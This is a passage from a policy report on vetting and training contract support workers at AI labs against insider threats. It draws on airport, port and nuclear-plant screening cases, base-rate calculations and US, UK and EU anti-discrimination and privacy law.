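Omri Goren got a job cleaning an Israeli defence minister's home even though he had served four prison sentences. Sharif Mobley, an American labourer, passed federal background checks to work at US nuclear plants as late as 2008. Two years later Yemen was holding him as a suspected militant with links to al-Qaeda.

Goren had convictions that vetting could have found, so more careful checks would probably have stopped him. They probably would not have stopped Mobley, because the published accounts mention nothing in his records that should have kept him out.

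### What each check can reveal

Each of the usual checks covers a small part of a person's history.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A false name or borrowed documents | Anything people do under their real names |
| Right to work | Whether the person may legally take the job | Honesty, which doesn't depend on immigration status |
| Criminal record | Past convictions, and often arrests | Crimes that nobody detected |
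| Credit | Heavy debts, which a recruiter could offer to pay | Grievance, ideology and secret income |
| References | Invented jobs, unexplained gaps, past dismissals | Whatever a former employer prefers not to mention |
| Continuing review | New arrests or debts, changes in behaviour | Changes that nobody notices or reports |

American airports offer unusually detailed evidence of how these checks work on a large scale. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over passenger and baggage screening from private companies. TSA hired about 55,600 screeners in less than a year. *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004), by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), examines how TSA vetted them.

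TSA planned four checks on each screener. The first compared fingerprints with the FBI's criminal records, usually within three days. The second searched commercial databases, credit files and terrorist watchlists. For the third, contractors were supposed to phone employers, schools and references. The fourth, a slower government check, repeated much of this work in writing and verified citizenship.

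About 15 per cent of the fingerprint results suggested a criminal record, but many listed an arrest but not whether it had led to a conviction. One airport fingerprinted its screeners again and decided that 38 had disqualifying histories. For 32 of the 38, inspectors found arrests with no recorded outcome, and TSA disqualified ten of those 32 after further research. Only one of the 38 had a clearly disqualifying conviction. An employer who rejected everyone with an entry in the database would have turned away many people who had never been convicted.

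TSA also treated bad debts of more than $5,000 as a main reason for rejection. Debt may make a bribe more tempting, but many honest people on a cleaner's wage owe money. A credit check could also miss somebody whose debts a foreign intelligence service has paid off.

Reference checks are easy to skip. Of 211 government checks inspectors sampled, 200 reached the decision stage with something missing, usually a reply from an employer or referee. Exchange Monitor's *DOE IG* reports that the main contractor cleaning up a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio skipped required reference checks on new staff for three fiscal years. A cleaner who has worked through several agencies may have a reference from somebody who never met them.

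Even an identity check depends on complete and accurate records. DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) found thousands of airport workers' records with possible gaps or errors, such as an initial instead of a first name or a missing social security number. Searching a watchlist with only an initial and a surname can miss a listed person and flag several workers by mistake.

A check also does little good if the worker starts before anyone reads the result. In the 2004 sample, about two thirds of screeners had begun work before anyone ruled on their fingerprint checks. At one airport, 12 of 13 screeners who failed the fingerprint check kept active badges for 89 to 255 days afterwards.

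DHS Office of Inspector General (2005) reported that TSA had fired 37 baggage screeners for theft, 36 of whom had started work before their background checks. Many honest screeners had also started before theirs, since more than half of the workforce still had a check outstanding in May 2003. The figure therefore doesn't show that the checks would have identified the thieves.

Deeper checks cost far more. In 2002 the federal government's basic check cost $85 a person, a version with an interview cost $405, and a full background investigation cost $2,410. At those prices, checking 2,000 support workers would cost $170,000, $810,000 or $4.8 million. The more expensive checks rely more on interviews, which can reveal things that no database holds.

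### Workers who turn later

Mobley worked as a labourer at the Salem and Hope Creek reactors in New Jersey, and at other plants, from 2002 to 2008. He mostly came for a few weeks at a time, when a reactor shut down for refuelling, according to Electricity Forum's *Beef up nuclear employee screening*. Security Magazine, citing CNN, reports that he worked at five nuclear sites. It also says that the FBI was investigating him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda, and that he was accused of killing a security agent while trying to escape from a hospital in Yemen's capital. Neither account describes any harm to a nuclear plant.

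His alleged radicalisation dates from 2006, so he passed at least one check after it. Repeating the checks more often might have made no difference, because a new belief doesn't appear in a criminal or credit record. Colleagues might have noticed a change, but few people get to know a temporary labourer who moves from plant to plant.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) lists faith in background checks among the main mistakes that organisations make about insiders. Bunn and Sagan, two American specialists in nuclear security, collected failures from armies, banks, bodyguard units and elsewhere so that nuclear managers could learn from them. They caution that the checks often miss warning signs, and that an employee who is trustworthy when hired may change or come under pressure later.

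Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had worked for years at a Russian nuclear plant before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank, where two managers had to open the vault together. The thieves defeated this two-person rule by kidnapping both managers' families and forcing the men to help. Vetting could not have prevented the kidnapping. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

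Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which security had failed, so their guide can't show how many thieves vetting has rejected or deterred from applying. They still recommend screening and monitoring staff, but also protecting valuable material as if some of the people who passed might steal it.

Many specialists want to replace occasional checks with continuous ones. INSA's *Human Resources and Insider Threat Mitigation* (2020) argues that most insiders who commit crimes change over time and give warning signs, so screening at hiring is not enough. GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026), a study by Congress's audit office, describes how the US government already monitors everyone who holds the port workers' security card in near real time.

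That kind of monitoring can detect a new conviction, but not a change of loyalty that never reaches a database. People have to report such changes, and Bunn and Sagan describe a case in which this failed. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. For years he had openly defended suicide bombers to colleagues and supervisors. Nobody began the procedure to remove him because it was long and cumbersome, and his official evaluations stayed positive. The Army kept more detailed files locally and destroyed them whenever an officer moved.

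A lab's contractors could easily repeat this failure. If a client complains that a cleaner has been acting strangely, the agency can move the cleaner to another client without disclosing the complaint.

### Two insiders among 2,000 workers

A screening method can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that two of a lab's 2,000 support workers will become harmful insiders, and that a screen flags half of such insiders and 5 per cent of everyone else. On average, it will flag one of the two insiders and about 100 of the other 1,998 workers.

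A flagged worker therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being an insider. Dismissing everyone flagged would put 100 harmless people out of work and leave the second insider in place, further protected by having passed the vetting.

The result improves if somebody then reviews each flagged case, talks to the worker and looks for new information. The next table shows what happens if this review wrongly clears one insider in five and correctly clears either 90 or 99 per cent of the harmless workers.

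| Procedure | Insiders still flagged | Harmless workers still flagged | Chance that a flagged worker is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Screen, then a review that clears 90% of harmless workers | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |
| Screen, then a review that clears 99% of harmless workers | 0.8 | 1 | 44% |

Even the best of these procedures misses more than half of the insiders, because the first screen already missed one of the two insiders. If each review takes three hours of a security officer's time at $60 an hour, 101 reviews cost about $18,000, which is little compared with the harm they prevent. But the reviewer needs new evidence, because someone who only rereads the same incomplete arrest record will tend to repeat the original mistake.

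The US National Research Council published a similar calculation in its 2003 study of lie detectors. The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies. About 1,600 innocent employees would also fail. If the test were lenient enough to fail only about 40 people, eight of the ten spies would pass.

Screening fewer people also reduces the harm. If only 100 of the 2,000 workers can reach anything valuable, a lab that applies the screen only to those 100 will wrongly flag about five. The chance that a flagged worker is an insider stays the same unless insiders are more common in that group. They may be, since people who recruit insiders look for workers with access.

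### The port workers' card

Real programmes have made errors on a similar scale. American port workers need a Transportation Worker Identification Credential, or TWIC, to enter secure areas without an escort. Congress ordered the checks for this card after the 2001 attacks because it feared terrorism at ports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) looks at criminal records, immigration status and other databases. A rejected applicant can appeal if the information is wrong, or ask for a waiver by showing that a conviction doesn't make them a security risk.

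*A Scorecard on the Post-9/11 Port Worker Background Checks* (Emsellem, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2009) covers the first two years of the checks. At least 1.25 million workers had enrolled, and the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had initially denied almost 54,000 of them, or about 4 per cent. It had then granted about 22,000 appeals and 2,000 waivers, nearly every challenge it had decided, and about 7,000 more were pending. TSA therefore decided on review that at least 44 per cent of its initial denials should not stand.

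Another 13,148 workers never challenged their denials and lost the chance of a card. Emsellem and colleagues think many would have won. That seems likely, although people with serious recent convictions may have been more inclined to give up.

Many of the errors came from arrest records, which had also caused problems in the airport programme. TSA denied applicants whose FBI file showed an arrest but no outcome, and left them to prove that the arrest had not led to a conviction. William Truxton, a steamship clerk in Philadelphia, was out of work for five months although prosecutors had dropped all the charges against him. His family sold their furniture, lost their car and received an eviction notice before TSA approved his card.

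The burden fell more heavily on African American and Latino workers. African Americans made up 14 per cent of port workers, but in the sample of Emsellem and colleagues they made up 54 per cent of waiver applicants and 41 per cent of those who appealed over a criminal record. Latino workers made 29 per cent of those appeals, nearly twice their share of the workforce. After an initial denial, white applicants waited an average of 180 days for approval, African Americans 200 and Latinos 243.

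These figures come from several hundred workers whom the National Employment Law Project had helped, so they may not represent all applicants, but TSA had published nothing better. The criminal-record pattern is plausible because most of the workers' challenges on those grounds involved drug offences, for which American police and courts have arrested and convicted African Americans in disproportionate numbers. The longer waits for Latino workers may be partly due to the lack of translation, since immigration or citizenship questions accounted for more than 40 per cent of the workers' cases.

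The card's effect on security is much harder to judge. More than two million people held one by 2025. GAO counted 888 deficiencies and, more seriously, 83 violations in the six years to 2024, including cases of people entering secure areas without an escort. These figures measure how well ports follow the rules, but they don't show whether the rules have prevented an attack. The identity check is also weaker than it sounds, because only cruise terminals currently have to compare a cardholder's fingerprints with the card, and other high-risk sites have until 2029 to start.

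The appeals and waivers are the best part of the programme. Without them, at least 24,000 more people would have lost their access under the same checks. Most appeals succeed, but the right to appeal helps only people who can use it, and the Center for Employment Opportunities, which helps people with criminal records find work, calls the process "opaque and complicated".

### Airport screeners who were not citizens

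The law that created the TSA required every federal airport screener to be a US citizen. About a quarter of the country's 28,000 screeners were permanent residents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airport Screener Curb Is Rejected* (2002). The share was about 40 per cent in Los Angeles and over half in San Francisco, Miami and several other cities.

The Justice Department defended the citizens-only rule by pointing out that non-citizens had penetrated the aviation system and carried out the 2001 attacks, The Nation's *The Great Airport Fire-Off* reports. It also argued that the rule would help restore public confidence. Confidence matters after a hijacking, but the hijackers had boarded as passengers, and none had worked as a screener.

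Nine screeners sued, eight of them permanent residents and one from American Samoa, whose people are US nationals but not automatically citizens. They pointed out that the rule barred non-citizens from searching passengers' bags but still let them work at airports as pilots, mechanics, guards and aircraft cleaners. In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim*, federal judge Takasugi accepted that aviation security was a compelling aim, but would not assume, at that early stage of the case, that excluding every non-citizen was the least restrictive way to achieve it.

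On 15 November 2002 the judge barred the government from enforcing the rule while the case continued. The order protected only the nine plaintiffs, and by then TSA had filled nearly all the jobs. The Nation says that more than 8,000 immigrant screeners lost their jobs, while Fox News gives the American Civil Liberties Union's estimate of 7,000. Congress later made people from American Samoa and other territories eligible but continued to bar permanent residents.

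The rush to replace the old workforce weakened security in at least one respect, because some experienced immigrants lost their jobs to people who had not been fully checked. The Vindicator's *Official cites lax security in hiring of screeners* reports that in May 2003 more than 18,000 screeners who had worked for at least five months still lacked fingerprint or other checks. TSA had also hired 85 convicted felons, whom it later fired.

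Bad vetting also harmed some of the new recruits. Between about March and July 2003, 309 dismissed screeners challenged TSA's decisions, and TSA reinstated 129 of them, or 42 per cent. Some had been mistaken for other people. TSA usually dismissed people before hearing their explanations, although the personnel manual it had adopted required it to hear them first.

The available tests can't show whether the citizenship rule improved screening, because they didn't compare citizens with non-citizens. Undercover testers compared federal screeners with those at five airports that kept private companies. Ervin (2004), in *Statement of Clark Kent Ervin*, told Congress that the two groups had performed "equally poorly". GAO also found weaknesses in both and warned that the results couldn't be generalised. The screeners' lawyers said that no government report had ever linked citizenship to poor screening.

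### Badges at Charles de Gaulle

French authorities assessed workers individually rather than excluding a whole category. Between May 2005 and November 2006, they withdrew the badges of 72 workers at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris, most of them Muslims. The Independent's *Paris airport strips 70 Muslim staff of security clearance* says they were mainly aircraft cleaners and baggage handlers. Without badges, they could not enter the secure areas where they worked.

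Jacques Lebrot, the official in charge of airport security, said that an anti-terrorism investigation had found a "vulnerability or danger" in each case. According to The Irish Times' *72 Muslim staff at Paris airport seen as 'danger'*, he alleged that some of the men had been to training camps in Afghanistan and Pakistan. He said another was friends with Richard Reid, who had tried to blow up a flight from Paris with a bomb in his shoe.

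Christophe Chaboud, who led the inquiry, gave a subtler reason in AviationPros' *Charles de Gaulle Airport Handling Cultural Baggage* (2006). He said people who moved in radical circles were not necessarily terrorists, but terrorists might recruit them. That is a reasonable concern about anyone who can put a bag on a plane. But he also said staff had to choose between worshipping at a radical mosque and working at the airport, which comes close to treating a place of worship as proof of risk.

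The government said it had examined each file separately. The Assemblée nationale's *Question au Gouvernement n° 3033*, a record of questions in the French parliament, gives the number of badge holders as 80,000. About 16,600 Muslims worked at the airport, so even if all 72 people who lost their badges were Muslim, that was only about one Muslim worker in 230.

The workers complained that they couldn't answer the accusations. Officials withheld the evidence to protect their sources, and prosecutors charged none of the men with a crime. The men said investigators had asked about their prayer habits. Their lawyers found that some of the intelligence reports contained misspelt names, incorrect licence numbers and errors about relatives, which a worker can't correct without seeing the file.

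A senior counter-terrorism official told Time that the police would have questioned the men if they had been a real threat. That standard is too strict, since an employer may have good reason to keep someone away from aircraft without enough evidence for an arrest. But the official had a point that the authorities were acting unusually. A far-right presidential candidate had recently published a book about Islamists at the airport, and the interior minister was also running for president.

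In the first court cases, four of the nine workers got their badges back. Associated Press' *Court in France Reinstates Badges of 2 Airport Workers* reports that a court restored two badges and refused to restore five, after the authorities had returned two others themselves. A minister told parliament that the state had won seven of the nine cases, which would match the Associated Press count if he included the two badges the authorities had returned as wins for the state.

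Islam in Europe (2008), a blog summarising an Agence France-Presse report, says that France's highest administrative court ordered another badge returned in February 2007. It also says that a prosecutor dropped the discrimination case in 2008 after concluding that the men had lost their badges because of their behaviour, not their religion.

In a 2009 written answer (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 30892*), the interior ministry said that the airport's security official had made no adverse decision based on religion "since summer 2007", which raises the question of what happened before then. It also reported that judges had upheld every decision he made on state-security grounds in the first seven months of 2008, which suggests that the later cases were better prepared.

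None of these sources identifies an attack that the withdrawals prevented, but this doesn't prove the withdrawals were useless, because a successful exclusion might leave no trace. AviationPros' *French Fear Extremists May Work at Paris Airport* (2006) reports that some terrorism experts thought the authorities had acted too slowly, and that about a dozen other suspects still worked in the most restricted areas.

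Bunn and Sagan describe how, in 1984, after Indian troops had attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of Indira Gandhi's compound. She refused, and two of her Sikh guards assassinated her. The officials were right about the danger, but the case is weak support for excluding a lab's cleaners by group. The officials were dealing with a few armed men beside one obvious target during a violent crisis, and they proposed moving the guards, not dismissing them. A lab's cleaners present nothing like that risk, and the lab can keep all of them away from its most sensitive rooms without asking about their religion or birthplace.

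### Personality tests

Some researchers would look for dangerous character traits instead of past conduct. A 2022 RAND literature review by Black and colleagues links deliberate insider acts to traits such as narcissism, deceitfulness and emotional coldness. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann propose developing tests for malevolence that people can't fake, and using them to screen candidates for very powerful positions. They worry, among other things, about what malevolent people might do with advanced AI.

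Testing a few people with exceptional power makes more sense than testing thousands of cleaners, because each of those few could do far more damage than a cleaner. But no one has yet developed a test that can't be faked. Applicants can often guess which answers on an ordinary questionnaire look honest, and a recruited spy has a strong reason to practise.

Employers already use integrity tests, which ask about attitudes to theft and past misconduct or measure related traits. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies of them. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, scores had a correlation of 0.42 with misconduct that workers admitted, 0.15 with misconduct in employers' records, and 0.11 with misconduct reported by other people. Some of the higher correlation with admitted misconduct may arise because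 people who admit faults in one questionnaire also admit them in another.

Even 0.15 could help an employer reduce ordinary misconduct across a large workforce. Espionage is much rarer, and there are far too few known cases at AI labs to find out whether any test predicts it.

Suppose that one worker in ten has a trait that doubles the chance of becoming an insider, and that a test detects it perfectly. If a lab screened 2,000 workers, two of whom would be expected to become insiders, and rejected everyone with the trait, it would turn away 200 people and exclude about 0.36 insiders on average, or one for roughly every 550 people rejected. Real tests are less accurate, and support workers answering in a second language may get misleading scores.

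US nuclear plants have had to carry out psychological assessments before granting unescorted access since the early 1990s. Mobley presumably passed one.

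## How can a lab extend vetting and training without discriminating?

A lab that wants to vet its contractors as carefully as its own staff needs to know the legal limits before it writes a policy, because the simplest policies, such as refusing everyone with a criminal record or everyone from a hostile country, are often illegal. Google DeepMind is based in London, while OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where federal, state and city law all restrict what an employer may do with a worker's past.

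### Neutral rules that fall harder on some groups

In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina electricity company that required recruits to its better jobs to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. These requirements excluded far more black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were closely related to the work. The Court held that this broke the law even if the company hadn't intended to discriminate.

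Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others without sufficient business need. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025*, a briefing by the law firm Franczek, lists criminal background checks among the policies workers have challenged under this doctrine.

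A lab that barred anyone with a conviction from cleaning its offices would probably exclude black applicants more often than white ones, as the port workers' card did. The lab would then have to show that the rule was job-related and necessary to the business. Even if it did, the applicants could still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that excluded fewer black applicants. If cleaners have no reason to enter the research rooms, keeping those rooms locked is an obvious alternative.

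Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates job discrimination, then set out to close every pending complaint based only on disparate impact and tell the workers they could sue on their own, according to National Law Review. The EEOC's newest enforcement plan, adopted on 4 June 2026, also gives these cases the lowest priority, according to Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*.

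Five days later the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact rules were unconstitutional. Under its opinion, an employer only has to show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department said businesses could now use criminal background checks, among other practices, without fear of liability merely because the results differ between groups.

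A lab would be unwise to rely on the Justice Department's opinion that disparate impact liability under Title VII is unconstitutional. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. Workers can still bring their own cases, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*. Few cleaners can afford a lawyer, so the opinion reduces a lab's chance of facing a claim more than it changes what the lab may lawfully do.

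On 28 October 2026 the EEOC also withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, over the objections of JustLeadershipUSA (2026), a group that campaigns for people with convictions. The guidance had told employers to weigh the seriousness of the offence, the time since then and the nature of the job. Employers may keep any lawful practices they adopted because of it. Winston & Strawn's *California FEHC Further Limits Employers’ Use of Criminal History* (2017) explains that California's own rules largely copied the guidance, so employers there mostly have to keep those practices.

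### A conviction in San Francisco

Suppose a cleaning firm wants to place a man with a burglary conviction at a lab in San Francisco. Neither the firm nor the lab may ask about his record until he has a conditional offer of work. If an outside company compiles the background report, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the employer to tell him about the report in a separate document and get his written permission.

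San Francisco's *Fair Chance Ordinance*, which covers contract and agency work of at least eight hours a week, requires employers to ignore convictions more than seven years old and most arrests that didn't lead to a conviction. The seven-year limit weakens security. If Omri Goren's convictions had all been that old, a San Francisco employer would have had to disregard them.

If the burglary was three years ago, the employer may consider it but has to judge the man individually. The California Civil Rights Department's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated Decision Systems* (2025) bases the test on whether the conviction has a "direct and adverse relationship" with the specific duties of the job. Burglary is plainly relevant to working alone at night among other people's desks, but much less relevant to serving lunch in a busy canteen.

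Before refusing him, the employer must name the conviction, give him a copy of the report and a summary of his federal rights, and wait for his answer. State law gives him at least five business days to respond, plus five more if he disputes the record's accuracy, and city law gives him seven calendar days. CDF Labor Law's *San Francisco Fair Chance Ordinance Amendments Take Effect August 2026* (2026) adds that, since August, the employer has had to acknowledge his reply within 14 days and reach a final decision within 30. The employer must withdraw the planned refusal if he makes a reasonable showing that it rests only on a conviction unrelated to the job. If the employer still refuses him, federal law requires it to send another notice that identifies the company that compiled the report and explains how to dispute it.

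These rules exempt jobs where the law requires a criminal check, but RAND's security levels are only advice, so they wouldn't trigger the exemption. A lab also can't avoid the rules by letting someone start work before the check, because California still treats that person as an applicant.

California bars most employers from using credit checks, but makes an exception for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets. A lab that keeps its cleaners away from trade secrets therefore has little need to check their credit and no legal basis for doing so.

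### Citizenship, nationality and privacy

American immigration law forbids most employers to prefer citizens over permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. Workers on temporary visas don't have it, but Title VII protects them, like everyone else, from discrimination based on national origin.

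Export controls can require a company to get a licence before it shares certain technology with some foreign nationals, but they treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum like citizens. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents in the name of export compliance. A lab should first decide whom it may hire, and separately decide whether it needs a licence to share particular technology with them.

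Workers may also object to vetting on privacy grounds. In NASA v. Nelson (2011), 28 contract employees at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory challenged background checks that the government had begun to require for contractors with long-term access to its buildings. They worked for the California Institute of Technology, which runs the laboratory for NASA. The checks required employees to disclose any illegal drug use in the past year and any treatment for it. They also involved asking referees and former landlords whether they had reason to doubt the employee's honesty.

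All eight Supreme Court justices who took part sided with NASA. Six of them assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some personal information, and found the questions reasonable for an employer to ask. They saw no good reason to treat contractors differently from civil servants doing equivalent work.

This last point supports giving contractors and employees in a lab's sensitive posts the same checks. But Nelson concerned the government's own checks, and the federal Constitution doesn't restrain private companies in the same way, though California's constitution does protect privacy against private businesses. Nelson also wasn't about discrimination, so a lab can't cite it to defend a check that mostly excludes one group.

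### British and European limits

The UK's Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race, so a British lab that rejects people for being Iranian is discriminating directly. It has only narrow defences, such as that the rejection was a proportionate measure to safeguard national security. A rule that applies to everyone but disadvantages some groups is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

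Most British employers may request only a basic criminal check, which leaves out "spent" convictions. A conviction that led to a prison sentence of a year or less normally becomes spent a year after the sentence ends, so the check may show less about a cleaner than an American employer would expect. The regulator that licenses security guards can see more than a basic check shows.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation lets a company handle criminal-record data only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. Because national laws can differ, a lab with offices in Paris and Dublin may need two procedures. The EU's code of practice for AI companies recommends background checks on some contractors, but a voluntary code doesn't by itself authorise a lab to handle criminal records. EU equality law prohibits discrimination based on ethnic origin or religion. Its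 main directives don't cover nationality, but free-movement rules protect EU citizens from nationality discrimination, and a ban on one nationality could still amount to ethnic discrimination.

### Who answers for a subcontractor's check?

A lab that pays another firm to check workers still carries some of the legal risk. California's definition of an employer includes labour contractors, their clients, staffing agencies and the vendors that evaluate criminal records, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Approves Amended Regulations on Employers’ Consideration of Criminal History* (2023). National Law Review's *California’s Modified Background Regulations Take Effect October 1st* confirms that clients and labour contractors must both comply.

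A lab therefore can't have an agency do what the lab may not do itself. Under the California Civil Rights Council's *Additional Modifications to Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2023), a client breaks the rules merely by telling a labour contractor to send only workers without convictions. One of the state's definitions covers any business that gets workers from a pool, as a client of a large cleaning agency often does. A lab might still argue that cleaning isn't part of its usual business, which matters to another definition, but that argument looks too weak to base a policy on, particularly as the state has stepped up its investigations, according to Seyfarth.

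In Britain, the Equality Act protects contract workers from discrimination by the firm they are sent to, and forbids that firm from instructing an agency to discriminate. American federal law is less clear. A client that controls enough of the work may count as a joint employer under Title VII, and anyone who uses a background report to turn someone away should assume they have a legal duty to notify that person.

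The lab could write the vetting standard and have the agency carry out the check. The agency would keep the personal file and tell the lab only whether the worker had passed. This would mean fewer copies of workers' criminal records, but the lab would be relying on the agency's word, so it should have an outside auditor inspect a sample of files.

### Setting the check by what a post can reach

The fairest rule is to hold everyone who enters a sensitive room alone to the same vetting and training standard, whoever employs them. Anyone who hasn't met it, including an engineer from another team, needs an escort. This rule is also good for security, and the lab doesn't have to decide whether cleaners as a class are trustworthy.

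The next table shows a possible scale. Each level includes the checks above it, within whatever limits local law sets.

| What the worker can reach alone | Check |
|---|---|
| Canteen, lobby and offices with nothing sensitive on show | Identity and right to work |
| Ordinary research floors, or accounts with narrow permissions | Confirmed work history; recent, relevant convictions |
| Sensitive project rooms, server halls, locks and cameras, or resets of powerful accounts | An interview, a conversation with a referee and a review every year or two |

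Before moving a post up this scale, a lab should ask whether it can cut the post's access instead. Workers who can't reach anything sensitive don't need to be asked about an old conviction or an unpaid debt.

Vetting everyone to the same standard can still be unfair. An engineer can usually name a manager at a well-known company as a referee, while a cleaner may have worked for five agencies, two of which no longer exist. Pay slips or tax records could confirm the cleaner's work history just as well. The lab could also accept a reference from someone who supervised the cleaner at a previous site, even if that person worked for a different firm.

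California law requires an employer to name the conviction behind a refusal, but not to explain its reasoning. A lab should explain anyway, because an applicant can't tell from "burglary, 2023" which part of the job is the problem. Someone other than the person who made the decision should hear the appeal, and a worker already on site should stay on normal pay during it, with restricted access if necessary. The port clerk William Truxton was out of work for five months. Paying a cleaner for ten three-hour shifts during an appeal would cost $750, assuming a wage of $25 an hour.

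Secret evidence is harder to deal with. If an intelligence agency warns a lab about a technician, the lab may be unable to tell the technician why. British employment tribunals can use a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the evidence and argues for the worker but normally can't discuss it with them. In Home Office v Tariq (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his clearance after the arrest of two relatives claimed race and religious discrimination. The UK Supreme Court allowed the special advocate procedure even though he might never learn the substance of the secret case against him. A private lab has no special advocates, but it could at least ask a retired judge to review its decision about the technician.

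### Counting refusals

To tell whether its standard works fairly, a lab has to count whom it turns away. Under a rough test in federal guidelines from 1978, a procedure probably has an unequal effect if one group's pass rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the group that passes most often. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, but California has adopted them into its own rules.

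The four-fifths test is a poor fit for vetting because most people pass. Suppose 190 of 200 white applicants and 80 of 100 black applicants pass a check. The pass rates are 95 and 80 per cent, and 80 is 84 per cent of 95, so the check passes the test. But the lab has refused 5 per cent of the white applicants and 20 per cent of the black applicants. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and under the guidelines, gaps in pass rates too small to fail the test can still matter. A lab should therefore compare refusal rates as well.

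A lab that checks 40 people a year might refuse only two, which is too few to compare refusal rates between groups. It could combine several years of results, or ask a cleaning firm that serves several labs to pool the numbers. Until there are enough refusals to compare, someone can check whether the reason for each one was relevant to the job.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unequal effects. The administration's lawyers think such testing pushes employers to make decisions by race. That can happen if managers respond by approving some applicants to improve the figures. Title VII already forbids adjusting test scores by race. But a lab that finds it is rejecting people over irrelevant drug convictions can drop that criterion for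 everyone. Keeping the group figures from the people who make individual decisions reduces the risk further, and California expressly allows employers to collect such data for statistics.

### Training that fits the job

The experiments at Twente and San Diego support giving staff short, recent warnings about a recognisable request. A cleaner might spend ten minutes of the first shift learning what to do if a stranger wants a door opened, offers money for waste paper or leaves an unfamiliar device behind a television. A guard could practise stopping a senior executive who has forgotten a badge, provided the executive takes part and thanks the guard afterwards.

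Workers should get this training in a language they speak well. San Francisco requires employers to post their fair-chance notice in English, Spanish, Chinese and any language that at least 5 per cent of a workplace's employees speak. The same threshold would be a reasonable start for security training, but a lab should still find an interpreter for smaller groups, such as two Amharic speakers on the night shift.

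Compulsory, job-related training also generally has to be paid, because US federal law counts it as working time. The rules on security searches vary by state. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law didn't entitle warehouse workers to pay for time spent waiting for exit searches, but in 2020 California's Supreme Court ruled that state law did entitle Apple store workers to pay for time spent waiting for bag searches. A Californian lab that searches its cleaners' bags should therefore expect to pay for the wait. Paying for it elsewhere would also be sensible, since unpaid nightly searches give workers a grievance.

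Giving 2,000 support workers four paid 20-minute training sessions a year would cost about $80,000, assuming $30 an hour including overheads. The lab would pay about as much for two or three rounds of the monthly device sweeps at a couple of sites, and the training would reach people whom no sweep covers.

Contract staff who have the right to challenge anybody need protection from retaliation by the lab as well as by their agency. If a guard delays a vice-president and the lab then asks for a different guard, the other guards will learn not to challenge senior staff. The lab could commit in its contract not to request anyone's removal for an honest challenge or report. Any removal request made soon after a report should need approval from someone outside the department that complained.

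Workers also need a way to reach the lab by phone, in their own language, without going through their supervisor, who may be the person they want to report. A worker who promptly reports their own mistake, such as holding a door open, should not normally be punished. If workers fear punishment, the lab will usually learn about a mistake only after someone has taken advantage of it.

### Contract terms

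Labs buy cleaning and security from firms that compete largely on price. If a lab adds vetting and training duties to the contract without paying for them, the contractor will probably sign but do little of either. The lab should list paid training hours and decent wages as separate items, so that a bidder can't win by leaving them out.

Higher pay reduces turnover, but it probably won't pay for itself. Suppose 40 cleaners each work 750 hours a year, and a raise of $2 an hour cuts the number of new cleaners from 40 a year to ten. The raise costs $60,000. If checking, badging and training each new cleaner costs $500, the lab saves only $15,000. For the other $45,000, it gets a crew who know one another and would notice an impostor. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the cleaners have access to.

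A lab can lose its vetted and trained workers all at once when it changes contractors. California's Displaced Janitor Opportunity Act generally requires a new cleaning contractor to keep the previous firm's janitors for 60 days. In Britain, employees often transfer to the new contractor automatically. Labour groups support such rules because they protect jobs, but the rules also keep a lab from having to give badges to an entirely new crew on the same day. A lab could write a longer retention period into its contract.

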